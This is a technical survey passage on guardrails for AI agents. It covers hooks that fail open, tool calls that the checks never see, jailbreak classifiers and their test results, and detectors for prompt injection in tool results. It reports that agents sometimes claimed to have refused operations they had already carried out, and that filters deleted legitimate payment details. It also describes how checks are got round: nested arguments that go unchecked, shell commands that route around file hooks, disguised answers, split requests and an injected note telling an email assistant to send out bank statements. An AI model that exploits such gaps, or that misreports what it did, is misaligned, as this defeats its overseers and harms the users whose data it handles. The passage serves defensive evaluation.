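Command hooks can also let a tool call through when they fail. Programs report how they ended with a number called an exit code, and 1 conventionally means failure. Claude Code blocks a tool call on exit code 2, but by default it treats 1 as a harmless error and lets the call continue, unless the hook has also printed a valid decision. A mistyped path has the same effect, because the script never runs. Anthropic suggests testing this by pointing the hook at a missing script and asking Claude to list some files. Claude Code refuses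 the call if onFailure is set to "block" and runs the command otherwise.

An SDK hook can also let the agent continue without waiting for its result. Such an asynchronous hook can't block a call, change it or add a note for the model, but it is suitable for logs and alerts. A shell script can cause the same problem by accident if it starts its check in the background and then exits. Claude Code stops reading the script's output shortly afterwards, so a later denial has no effect.

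A guardrail can also fail open because of its own logic. In a JavaScript example from OpenAI, the guardrail uses a second model to check whether a message is a request for maths homework, and it stops the run only if the result is "true". If the second model returns no result, the message goes through. A similar example in OpenAI's JavaScript guide has the condition reversed, so it would stop other requests and let homework requests through. A guardrail test needs at least one message that should be stopped and one that should be allowed.

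Some of these behaviours have changed between versions, so developers need to repeat failure tests after an update. Before version 2.1.208 of Claude Code, a tool call could still go ahead if the user interrupted the agent while a PreToolUse callback was running. The current version cancels the call.

When a check fails closed, an outage in the checking service stops the agent's work. For sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI still advises refusing the action if the review times out or becomes unavailable.

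### The AWS hook, line by line

The example from AWS shows how working code can leave part of an event unchecked. It defines a class called GuardrailHook for agents built with Strands. The constructor stores the details of an Amazon Bedrock guardrail and an optional list of tool names. If the developer gives no list, the hook applies to all tools. The next method registers three functions, one each for user input, tool calls and tool results.

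All three functions call a helper, _check, which sends text to Bedrock and treats it as safe unless Bedrock reports that the guardrail intervened. The helper doesn't handle errors, so if Bedrock is unreachable, the error passes to Strands. The example doesn't show whether the tool call then goes ahead. A developer would have to test this, or catch the error and cancel the call.

The first function, validate_inbound, searches the conversation backwards for the newest user message. It checks each block of text in that message and skips blocks without text, such as images. If a check fails, the function replaces the conversation with a notice. It doesn't cancel the run, so the model would normally answer the notice.

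The second function, validate_input, runs before a tool call. If the developer has supplied a list of tools and the called tool isn't on the list, the function returns without checking anything. Otherwise, it sends Bedrock only the argument values that are top-level strings. If Bedrock flags one, the function cancels the call.

Suppose a mail tool takes a list of recipients and a message object that contains a subject, a body and an attachment. Neither argument is a top-level string, so the function would finish without contacting Bedrock, and the email would go out. The log would show no blocked text, just as it would for a harmless email.

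The third function, validate_output, runs after the tool. It joins the text blocks in the result and sends them to Bedrock. If Bedrock flags the text, the function replaces the whole result with an error message. It ignores non-text blocks, so it would not check an image or a structured record returned in a separate block.

This function also labels the text "OUTPUT", so Bedrock applies the guardrail's output policies, even though a tool result is input to the model. A developer who wants to catch injected instructions should confirm that the relevant filter applies to text with this label.

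AWS suggests testing the code with a request to search for news about AI security. That is a harmless request, and the sample search tool returns a fixed phrase, so the test mainly shows that the agent still works with the hook attached. To find gaps, a developer could configure the guardrail to block an invented word and replace each real tool with a dummy that only records its calls. The next step is to put the word in each place where an argument or result can hold text. The code implies these outcomes:

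| Where the test word appears | What the example hook does |
|---|---|
| Top-level string argument | Checks it |
| Item in a list of arguments | Skips it |
| Field inside a nested object | Skips it |
| Argument of a tool that isn't on the developer's list | Skips it |
| Text block in a tool result | Checks it with the other text blocks |
| Another type of block in a tool result | Skips it |
| Text in the newest user message | Checks it |
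| Image in the newest user message | Skips it |

The invented word tests only whether text reaches the guardrail. Whether the guardrail recognises a real attack is a separate question.

One way to check nested arguments is to convert all the arguments into a single string first. OpenAI's Python example does this in a tool guardrail that searches for secret keys, but the equivalent JavaScript example examines only an argument called "text". Using a single string also lets a classifier judge the recipient and the attachment together. However, Python's standard function for this conversion writes accented and non-Latin letters as numeric codes by default, which could confuse a classifier, so tests should include messages in languages that use these letters.

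### Calls that the hook never receives

A hook can work correctly but not run on the call that causes the harm. Arcjet, a security vendor, describes a team that adds an input guardrail in OpenAI's SDK but finds that the agent's refund tool still runs. The guardrail screens the user's text and doesn't check whether the refund is authorised.

OpenAI's input and output guardrails don't check the agents in the middle of a chain. Tool guardrails partly make up for this, but the developer has to add them to each function tool, meaning a tool defined in the developer's own code. According to OpenAI, several other kinds of tool don't use these guardrails, including its hosted web search and file search, and its built-in tools for running shell commands and controlling a computer. The transfer of a task from one agent to another doesn't use them either. Hosted web search returns text written by strangers,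 so an agent that uses it needs another check on the results.

In the Claude Agent SDK, a matcher for a tool event checks only the tool's name, so a rule about a particular folder or recipient has to be in the hook's own code. Hooks in settings files can use a filter that also checks the tool's arguments, but Anthropic describes it as best-effort and recommends the permission system for firm rules.

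A small error in a matcher can disable a hook without warning. For example, a developer might write "mcp__memory" to cover every tool from an MCP server called "memory", but Claude Code would treat this as the full name of one tool and match nothing. Tools from a server that comes with a plugin have longer names, so a matcher with only the server's name misses them too. On Windows, Claude may run commands through PowerShell instead of Bash, and a hook that covers only Bash won't run on those commands.

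An agent can often reach the same result with different tools. An example hook from Anthropic checks the two main file-editing tools to prevent changes to a file that commonly holds passwords. Its matcher doesn't include the shell, so a shell command could still change the file. A hook that watches the file would run only after the change.

When a user mentions a file with the @ sign, Claude Code normally inserts the file's contents while building the prompt, without a tool call. So a PreToolUse hook on the file-reading tool doesn't run, even if the developer wrote it to protect that file. Developers can block particular files with a permission rule, or turn off the automatic insertion.

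A developer can look for these gaps by trying to cause the effect the security hook should prevent. For a protected file, this means having the agent try to read and change a dummy copy with every available tool that can do either, including the shell and any MCP tools. A logging hook without a matcher records nearly every tool call, so if a call appears in its log but not in the security hook's log, the security hook didn't run on that call. The @ reference needs a separate test because it won't appear in either log.

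## Do checks on messages and answers catch jailbreaks?

A hook that receives every message and answer can stop a jailbreak only if the check behind it recognises one. The strongest published results come from Anthropic, whose classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. There is less evidence on the checks that developers can attach themselves, and the results are mixed. Most of these tests also use chatbots, while a jailbroken agent can do harm through tool calls that a check on messages doesn't read.

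### How the classifiers work

A classifier scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system blocks text that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more jailbreaks but also blocks more harmless text.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains how Anthropic trains its classifiers. The team starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers of both kinds. The team translates and paraphrases these examples, applies known jailbreak techniques to them, and has a model invent new attacks. It also adds harmless conversations so the classifier learns not to block every mention of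 a chemical.

The input classifier scores the whole prompt. Output is harder to check because users expect to see an answer as the model writes it. Checking only the complete answer would mean either making users wait for it or letting them read it before the check. Anthropic's output classifier therefore produces a new score after every token, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold.

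To train it, the team labels each complete answer *y* = 1 if it is harmful and *y* = 0 if it isn't. The classifier has to predict this label from every partial version of the answer. For an answer of *T* tokens, the training loss is:

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE( *y*, *p*(*y* = 1 | first *k* tokens) ), summed over *k* = 1 to *T*

*p* is the score after *k* tokens, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the correct label. L_NTP is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, weighted by λ. During training, the team gradually replaces *p* with the highest score up to that token, because the system can't take back a decision to stop.

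Partial answers are hard to score, though, because a harmful answer and a harmless one can start with the same sentences. A standard loss pushes the score for that shared opening towards 0.5. Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), gives more weight in training to the tokens where the score is already high. It also averages the score over 16 tokens, so one odd word is less likely to stop a harmless answer.

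The system also has to act on the score in time. During Anthropic's first human tests, an implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One report looked like a complete jailbreak until the team found this error.

### What an output check adds

An attacker can word a request in many ways, but a useful answer has to contain the forbidden information. If someone hides a request in a role-play and the model replies in plain language, an output classifier can detect the forbidden content without identifying the trick.

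The attacker can respond by having the model disguise its answer too, for example by using innocent names for chemicals. An output classifier that reads only the answer may miss the harm. Anthropic trained its input classifier to block requests that set up such disguises, but Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that got past both classifiers by scattering the request through harmless text and, where necessary, disguising the answer. Their remedy is an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

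Disguises can also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent correctly, but only 32.3 and 49 per cent under two such attacks. The gap between the two attacks worries the team, because attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

A harmful request split over several turns is hard for both checks to catch because each message and each answer can look ordinary. The harm comes from combining them, so a check also needs the earlier turns. The AWS hook described in the previous section sends only the newest user message to its guardrail, so the guardrail would check each part separately. A check that reads the whole conversation does better, but it can't connect requests a user makes in different conversations.

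Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each classifier by replaying a random tenth of the prompts from their human tests. The attacks succeeded about 14 per cent of the time against the safety-trained model alone, 2 per cent with an input classifier, and 0.5 per cent with both input and output classifiers. The output classifier therefore stopped three-quarters of the attacks that the input classifier missed. Even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer only about 16 per cent of the time, probably because many testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers.

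Whether the same classifier checks the prompt or the answer seems to matter much less. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak guardrails, tested Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The average attack success rate was 22.7 per cent when Llama Guard checked the prompt and 22.5 per cent when it checked the answer.

### Anthropic's tests in 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, and the team estimates they spent 4,720 hours on it (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

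None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nine reports reached that level on more than six questions. Some of the best scores came from very long answers, which earned points by including a lot of material but were less useful than they looked.

However, the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable in a product. The team then built a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks. Of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, 86 per cent succeeded without classifiers and less than 5 per cent succeeded with them.

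In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, although the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. They also added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. These figures are often quoted together with the thousands of hours of human testing, but the human testers attacked a different system, which refused far too many requests. The system these figures describe was tested only against automated attacks.

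### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues had people test a practical two-stage system. The first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. These are numbers the model already computes as it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high enough, the system also runs a larger classifier and combines the two scores. About 5.5 per cent of traffic reached this second stage.

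The testers had eight questions this time. The team counted a jailbreak as "high-risk" if it got more than five of them answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table compares the new system with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design and two intermediate designs.

| System | Added compute, relative to the 2025 design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Refusals in real traffic |
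|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find, and no strategy produced answers to all eight questions at the required level. The refusal figure comes from running the system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026.

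The saving in compute is the clearest improvement. If the 2025 design still added about 24 per cent to the compute needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1 per cent. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because testers found so few jailbreaks and the team changed the questions and payments between rounds. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts on average, with about a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none.

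Most of the drop in refusals must come from something other than the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073 per cent.

Expert attackers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. The figures are all Anthropic's own, and they cover only one group of weapons-related topics, so they don't show how well the same method would stop fraud or harassment. The probe needs the model's activations, so only someone who runs the model can add it, not a developer who uses the model through an API.

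### Checks that developers can attach themselves

The jailbreak check in OpenAI's Guardrails library has a language model read the conversation and return a confidence score. According to OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, the check reads up to the last ten turns by default and looks for manipulation, such as role-play or attempts to override the system's instructions. It isn't meant to flag plainly harmful requests that don't use such tricks, so OpenAI recommends also running a moderation check.

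OpenAI tested the check on 4,000 conversations, half of them jailbreak attempts. The results depend heavily on the model behind it:

| Model behind the check | Jailbreaks caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 100% | 3.0 seconds |
| gpt-5 | 99.7% | 7.4 seconds |
| gpt-4.1-mini (the default) | 0% | 1.5 seconds |
| gpt-5-mini | 0% | 7.1 seconds |

The zero for the default model means that no threshold caught any jailbreaks while keeping the false-positive rate down to 1 per cent, presumably because the model gave some harmless conversations its highest scores. OpenAI's other figures imply that, at a looser threshold, the model could catch 90 per cent of jailbreaks with a false-positive rate of about 3 per cent. If one conversation in a thousand were a jailbreak, that would mean about 33 false alarms for each jailbreak caught. To catch 95 per cent, the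 check would have to flag practically every conversation.

The near-perfect scores may also be too high. Three-quarters of the jailbreaks in OpenAI's pool came from a single published collection. OpenAI used gpt-4.1 to write the harmless conversations, so a detector could partly rely on differences in style, and gpt-4.1 was also the best detector. The attacks didn't adapt to the detector, and a later section covers a study of twelve defences against attacks that do adapt. HiddenLayer, a security vendor, reports that it got harmful output past the Guardrails library without triggering an alert. This shows that a bypass exists, but not how often one would work.

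A configuration mistake can also disable the check. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, if a guardrail can't run, for example because its configuration names an invalid model, the library by default reports no violation and continues. A developer who wants an error instead has to turn on a strict setting.

Llama Guard 4 instead looks for harmful content, whether or not the user tried to manipulate the model. It is a 12-billion-parameter model that developers can run themselves on prompts or answers. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the type of harm. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reports that, on the company's own test set, the model caught 69 per cent of harmful answers in English and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of harmless ones. In seven other languages, it caught 43 per cent and wrongly flagged 3 per cent.

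Outside researchers have tested Llama Guard 4 specifically on jailbreaks. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) used more than 1,400 harmful queries and ten types of attack against three models. Llama Guard 4 detected 69 to 73 per cent of the jailbreaks when it checked both prompts and answers. OpenAI's moderation service detected 33 to 40 per cent. The researchers were also promoting a rival defence, which scored 93 to 94 per cent, and the models they protected were old and had weak safety training.

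The average combines very different results for individual attacks. Llama Guard 4 caught every attack that used one common text encoding, but only 54 per cent of a collection of real-world jailbreaks. It caught between 49 and 67 per cent of attacks from two automated methods that reword a request after each failure. Checking the answers as well added at most about five percentage points.

The false alarm rates are harder to compare. The overall scores reported by Chang and colleagues imply that Llama Guard 4 flagged hardly any of their 1,000 harmless prompts. In Meta's test, it flagged 11 per cent of harmless answers. A language model wrote Chang and colleagues' prompts to be safe, so they were probably easier to classify than Meta's harmless answers. A developer with many users who ask about medicine or security would need to test the classifier on their own traffic.

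### What changes when the model has tools

A jailbroken agent can send a fraudulent email or delete a database through a tool call and then finish with a harmless sentence.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) is an early benchmark for this problem. It has 110 basic harmful tasks, expanded to 440 by changing the level of detail and adding hints. The tasks cover 11 kinds of harm, and each needs two to eight simulated tools. Most of the grading uses fixed rules that check, for example, whether the agent sent an email to the right address. The agent can get partial credit, so the harm score measures how much of a task it completes.

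A jailbreak template designed for chatbots worked on agents after only small changes. It raised GPT-4o's harm score from 48.4 to 72.7 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 13.5 to 68.7 per cent. When Claude didn't refuse, it scored about as well on the harmful tasks as on similar harmless ones, so the jailbreak hadn't made it less capable. In some runs, an agent refused only after using several tools. These models are now outdated. The main experiments compared models and prompts without adding checks on messages or tool calls.

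In *LITMUS*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a real operating system. They connected six models to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and gave it 819 dangerous tasks. Some used a false claim of authority as a jailbreak, and others hid instructions in skill files, documents or web pages. After each task, the test checked what had changed on the computer, and a separate judge read the agent's final response. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent carried out 40.64 per cent of the high-risk operations.

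Agents sometimes said they had refused an operation that had already gone through. An output check would let such an answer through because it looks like a refusal. The 40.64 per cent may overstate the danger a little, because an administrator could legitimately request some of the tasks, such as stopping a remote-login service. A check on the tool call would need information about who was asking and what they were allowed to do. The main experiments in LITMUS compare models and don't measure how much an intercepting check would help.

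Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, come closer to testing one. They gave six models simulated tools in areas such as finance and medicine, then tried to get them to retrieve forbidden data. They ran each scenario with no monitoring, with rules that only recorded forbidden calls, and with rules that blocked them. Even when the system prompt told the models to verify that a request was authorised, in 219 cases a model attempted a forbidden call and then refused in its final answer. Those cases can include calls that the rules blocked.

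Blocking reduced leaks of personal data in all six models. It didn't make the models less likely to attempt forbidden calls, so the checks still had to catch each attempt. Blocking mode also removed personal data from tool results, so the reduction in leaks doesn't show how much stopping tool calls helped on its own. The benchmark used the same rules to define which calls were forbidden, so it can't measure how often such rules would miss a harmful call that their author hadn't foreseen.

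Existing message checks could cover some of this gap if they also read the arguments of each tool call before the framework runs it. Llama Guard 4 has a category for abuse of code-running tools, but Meta leaves that category out of its published averages. Anthropic's 2025 tests used a chatbot, and Sharma and colleagues say it is an open question how well their classifiers would work elsewhere. OpenAI's library applies its jailbreak check only to the agent's input and output, and runs a separate prompt injection check around tool calls.

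No published study seems to compare the harm done by the same jailbroken agents under message checks alone, tool-call checks alone, and both together. Two recent projects may provide part of the answer. *ToolSafe* (2026) develops a guardrail that judges each tool call as the agent works. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) places a model-based check before each tool call on AgentHarm tasks, but it studies the effect of skill files rather than jailbreaks.

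A developer could run a version of the missing comparison with AgentHarm, which pairs each harmful task with a harmless one on the same topic. Running both sets with each check on and off would show how much harm the check prevents and how much legitimate work it blocks.

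## Do checks on tool results catch injected instructions?

On standard benchmarks, the best checks on tool results stop nearly every injected instruction. They stop fewer when an attacker uses unfamiliar wording, and one commonly tested detector flags so many harmless results that the agent can barely do its job.

Agents read web pages, emails and files through tools, so most injected instructions reach the model in a tool result. A check on the user's message runs before these instructions arrive, but a check on the tool result can remove them before the model reads them.

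Zhao and colleagues doubt that checks on tool results can reliably catch injected instructions. They argue that tool results are too long and varied to inspect exhaustively, and that an attacker can build up an unsafe command over several steps, so no single result looks dangerous. Their system, ClawGuard, mostly checks tool calls, and scans tool results only to remove sensitive data such as access keys.

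### Searching for known wording

The simplest check searches the tool result for patterns, such as the word "ignore" followed closely by "instructions". It outputs the name of the matching rule, often with a severity score. Such rules are fast and easy to audit, but they miss paraphrases and can flag an article about prompt injection that quotes an attack.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a gate that intercepts each tool result before it joins the conversation. The gate runs several detectors, sorts their findings into nine families of attack, and applies the response the developer chose for that family or tool. The paper appeared in April 2026, and the July revision includes tests of the detectors in prompt-shield, an open-source library.

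Munirathinam ran the library's pattern rules alone on 8,276 attacks from three published collections, and the rules caught 63 per cent. They caught about 92 per cent of attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions and about 99 per cent of attempts to extract data, but only about 37 per cent of subtler attacks that read like ordinary requests. One of the collections, InjecAgent, consists of simulated tool results. The rules caught 85.2 per cent of its cases overall, but only 38.8 per cent of those that requested a harmful action in plain language.

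To close this gap, Munirathinam proposes seven techniques from other fields. Only two have results on benchmark datasets. A third passed a small scripted test, a fourth has only software unit tests, and the other three are still designs.

One of the two benchmarked techniques is sequence alignment, which biologists use to find related stretches of DNA despite mutations. The detector compares a text with 187 known attack phrases. It adds 3 points for an identical word and 2 for a word from the same group of synonyms, and subtracts 1 for an unrelated word or a gap. A four-word paraphrase that replaces every word with a listed synonym scores 8 points, compared with 12 for an exact match. The ratio, 0.67, is above the detector's threshold of 0.6.

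The other benchmarked technique looks for a change in writing style, because an injection adds a second author to a document. It measures nine features, such as average word length and the share of capital letters, in overlapping windows of 50 tokens. It then calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between neighbouring windows:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)

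*P* and *Q* are the feature profiles of the two windows, each scaled to add up to 1, and *M* is their average. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The detector flags a document if the largest divergence exceeds a threshold. It skips texts shorter than 100 tokens because its measurements are unreliable at that length. InjecAgent's tool results have a median length of about 20 tokens, so the detector would skip nearly all of them.

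The table shows what the pattern rules caught alone and with sequence alignment.

| Dataset | Attacks | Caught: rules alone | Caught: with alignment | Harmless items | Flagged: rules alone | Flagged: with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (mostly paraphrased attacks) | 60 | 1 | 14 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| NotInject (harmless text with attack-like words) | 0 | – | – | 339 | 3 | 13 |
| LLMail-Inject (attacks from a Microsoft challenge) | 1,000 | 978 | 980 | 0 | – | – |
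| AgentDojo tasks | 35 | 17 | 18 | 97 | 11 | 14 |
| AgentHarm tasks | 176 | 44 | 44 | 176 | 56 | 56 |
| Munirathinam's synthetic documents | 30 | 24 | 30 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Alignment helped most on the deepset collection, but it still missed 46 of the 60 attacks. The high score on LLMail-Inject does not measure false alarms because that sample contains no harmless mail. The 35 attacks and 97 harmless items in the AgentDojo test match the numbers of attacker goals and user tasks in a recent version of the benchmark, so the test seems to classify those requests on their own, without the surrounding tool results. AgentHarm measures harmful requests from users, so an injection detector has little to find there.

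The style detector also caught all 30 attacks in the synthetic documents, but Munirathinam had written those documents knowing what the detectors measure. A second test used 50 new documents, 30 of which contained an attack in the same tone as the surrounding text. The style detector caught none of these attacks and wrongly flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents. Together, the rules, alignment and style detectors caught 22 of the 30 attacks, again with two false alarms. They caught all six attempts to extract data but only one of six attempts to reveal the system prompt. These rates are rough because the test used so few documents.

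One technique, tried in a scripted test, tracks inputs that score just below the detector's blocking threshold. After ten such inputs from one source, the detector became stricter and blocked an eleventh with a slightly lower score. This could slow an attacker who keeps rewording an email, but an input from a different source still passed. Another technique, which has only unit tests, adds a fake tool that no legitimate task needs, so a call to it suggests that the agent has been hijacked.

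Munirathinam also tested sequence alignment against an attacker who knows its published synonym lists. The method had caught 19 of 20 attacks in their original wording but caught none of the reworded versions.

### Trained detectors

A trained detector scores a tool result, as the classifiers in the previous section score messages and answers. It can recognise a paraphrased injection that no rule lists, but it may misjudge text unlike its training examples. Tool results are often lists, records and short confirmations, which don't resemble ordinary prose.

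*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured how often such detectors flag harmless tool results. ProtectAI v2, which many studies use for comparison, flagged 30.1 per cent of harmless results from AgentDojo and would have stopped 69.1 per cent of the tasks. PIGuard flagged 29.5 per cent of results and would have stopped 59.8 per cent of tasks. Wolf Defender flagged only 0.9 per cent of results and would have stopped 3.1 per cent of tasks. Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models flagged at most 0.6 per cent of results, and Horizon-Labs flagged none. A low false-positive rate isn't enough on its own, since a detector that never flagged anything would have a false-positive rate of zero.

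ProtectAI v2 flagged 66.9 per cent of the structured tool results in τ-bench, a benchmark of conversational tasks. The flagged results contained no instructions, and a typical one was a confirmation message about a password. A developer who tested the detector on ordinary text would probably not notice this problem, because it flagged only 0.5 per cent of web pages and 1.2 per cent of emails. Detectors that did badly on AgentDojo's tool results also tended to do badly on τ-bench's, so a test on one set of real tool results predicts performance on another better than a test on general text does.

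When this detector runs inside an agent, its false alarms reduce the agent's utility. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections*, the detector reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 57.69 to 7.95 per cent, but utility without an attack fell from 83.02 to 41.49 per cent. On τ-bench, utility fell from 51.73 to 6.90 per cent. No attacks succeeded there, but the agent completed so few tasks that it also had few chances to do harm.

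A detector can also score each token instead of the whole text. *CommandSans* (Das and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to tag the tokens that belong to an instruction aimed at an AI system, and the hook then deletes only those tokens. One training example is an email that asks the recipient to post an application and make a payment, but also includes a note telling the recipient's email assistant to send bank statements to an outsider. The labels mark only the note, so the model learns not to tag instructions meant for people.

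This approach should cause fewer problems with documents that legitimately contain instructions. *PARSE* (2026) offers the untested hypothesis that such a tagger may still wrongly flag text in legal and financial documents, where words such as "shall" are routine, but notes that Das and colleagues found no significant loss of utility on five benchmarks. The tagger could also miss an injected instruction if an attacker writes it as if it were meant for a person.

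### Asking a language model

A developer can instead prompt a general language model to check whether a tool result contains injected instructions. The model needs no special training and can explain its verdict. Including the user's request in the prompt helps it tell relevant instructions from unrelated ones. However, the text it checks may mislead it, and it may flag ordinary instructions.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested this method on web pages. Among frontier models, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-positive rate, at 3.77 to 4.84 per cent depending on how the test presented the page. Its F1 score was 84.44 to 86.50. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. If half of the pages contained an attack, these figures would mean that Opus 5.5 caught about 76 to 80 per cent of the attacks. Llama 3.1 8B also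 had a low false-positive rate, but its F1 score was below 27, so it must have missed most attacks.

The same study compared each model's verdicts with its behaviour. In 74.15 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, it flagged the same injection when asked only to detect it. A separate check can therefore be useful even if it uses the same model as the agent. In the other quarter or so of these cases, the model missed the injection, so the check would have failed too. A different model might miss different attacks, although these figures don't test that.

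### Extracting only the expected data

A hook can also pass on only the data the agent needs, without trying to identify attacks. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes one way to do this. When the agent calls a tool, a language model states what data it expects, its format, and what limits the values should obey. After the tool returns, the model extracts the data that fits and discards the rest. If an agent looks up a contact's email address, it receives only the address, without any instruction hidden in the contact's notes.

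This method doesn't help when the agent needs a long passage, because the planted text may be part of that passage. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second step called CheckTool. It gives the text to a model, and if the model requests a tool, the model removes the part that prompted the request. CheckTool would miss an injection that only tries to change the final answer, such as AgentDojo's hotel listing, because the model wouldn't need a tool to follow it.

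The team tested three open-weight models on AgentDojo. In the table, the attack is the strongest of three that the team tried, and the detector is ProtectAI's.

| Model | Utility: no defence | Utility: detector | Utility: extraction, then CheckTool | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: detector | Attack success: extraction, then CheckTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.86% | 39.18% | 48.45% | 26.45% | 4.11% | 0.53% |
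| llama-3.1-70b | 49.48% | 34.02% | 28.87% | 22.23% | 5.27% | 0.00% |
| qwen3-32b | 83.51% | 37.11% | 45.36% | 29.82% | 6.32% | 0.11% |

The two steps together nearly eliminated these attacks, but qwen3-32b lost almost half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The team found that models with stronger reasoning more often mistook ordinary data for an attack in CheckTool and deleted something the agent needed. Extraction worked better on its own for qwen3-32b. When the extracting model could also read the whole conversation, the agent completed 72.16 per cent of tasks. The attack success rate was about 1 per cent on average across the three attacks. (The team's own average is lower because it counts the runs without an attack as zeros.)

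Extraction also lets through false values that have the right format. Yu and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks up a doctor's email address to send a payment. If an attacker has planted a different address, that address also passes the check. AgentDojo mainly tests whether an attacker can trigger an unauthorised tool, so these results provide little evidence about whether extraction stops attacks that change a name, price or account number.

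### The Minimizer and the Sanitizer

*Indirect Prompt Injections*, published in October 2025, tests two filters, or "firewalls", each of which is a language model with a short prompt. The Minimizer runs before a tool call. It receives the user's task, the tool's description and the arguments, and removes information that the tool doesn't need. The Sanitizer runs on the tool result. It receives the user's task and the result, and returns an explanation, a verdict on whether the result was safe, and a cleaned copy, which is the only part the agent reads.

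The following results are for GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 83.02% | 50.01% | 57.69% |
| AgentDojo | Minimizer | 70.01% | 50.03% | 18.15% |
| AgentDojo | Sanitizer | 74.09% | 69.15% | 0.00% |
| AgentDojo | Both | 58.41% | 58.59% | 0.00% |
| τ-bench | None | 51.73% | 47.40% | 56.09% |
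| τ-bench | Sanitizer | 59.09% | 63.91% | 0.00% |
| Agent Security Bench | None | 72.83% | 68.75% | 68.75% |
| Agent Security Bench | Sanitizer | 64.25% | 63.42% | 16.33% |

On InjecAgent, which doesn't measure utility, the Sanitizer reduced the attack success rate from 8.3 to 0.3 per cent.

With firewalls in place, 16.33 per cent of attacks on Agent Security Bench still succeeded, although the paper claims "perfect security" on all four benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to the benchmark, which adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When they let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate without a defence fell from about 70 to 9.25 per cent.

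It is also unclear how much the Sanitizer reduces utility. The paper's main results give a utility of 74.09 per cent on AgentDojo, but a breakdown in the appendix gives 67.68 per cent for the same model and benchmark, so the loss is either 9 or 15 percentage points. The researchers examined nine user tasks that consistently got worse with the Sanitizer on. They attributed seven of the failures to the agent's mistakes and two to text the Sanitizer had removed.

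In one of those two cases, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. The Sanitizer treated the bill's request for a bank transfer to a particular account as unsafe, although bills normally include such a request. In the other, the Sanitizer deleted a harmless account number because it didn't match the landlord's account in the user's request. These examples are hard to reconcile with the paper's reported false-positive rate of zero. They use a stricter prompt than the one the paper gives for its main defence, so they may come from an earlier version.

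Benchmarks may also miss this kind of error. *AgentDyn* (Li and Wen, 2026) points out that earlier benchmarks contain few helpful instructions from third parties. An agent has to act on such instructions when it follows a setup guide or pays a bill, but a filter that deletes them all would barely lower the agent's score on a benchmark with few of them. *AgentDyn* includes helpful instructions in its 60 tasks, which cover shopping, GitHub and daily life, and has 560 injection test cases.

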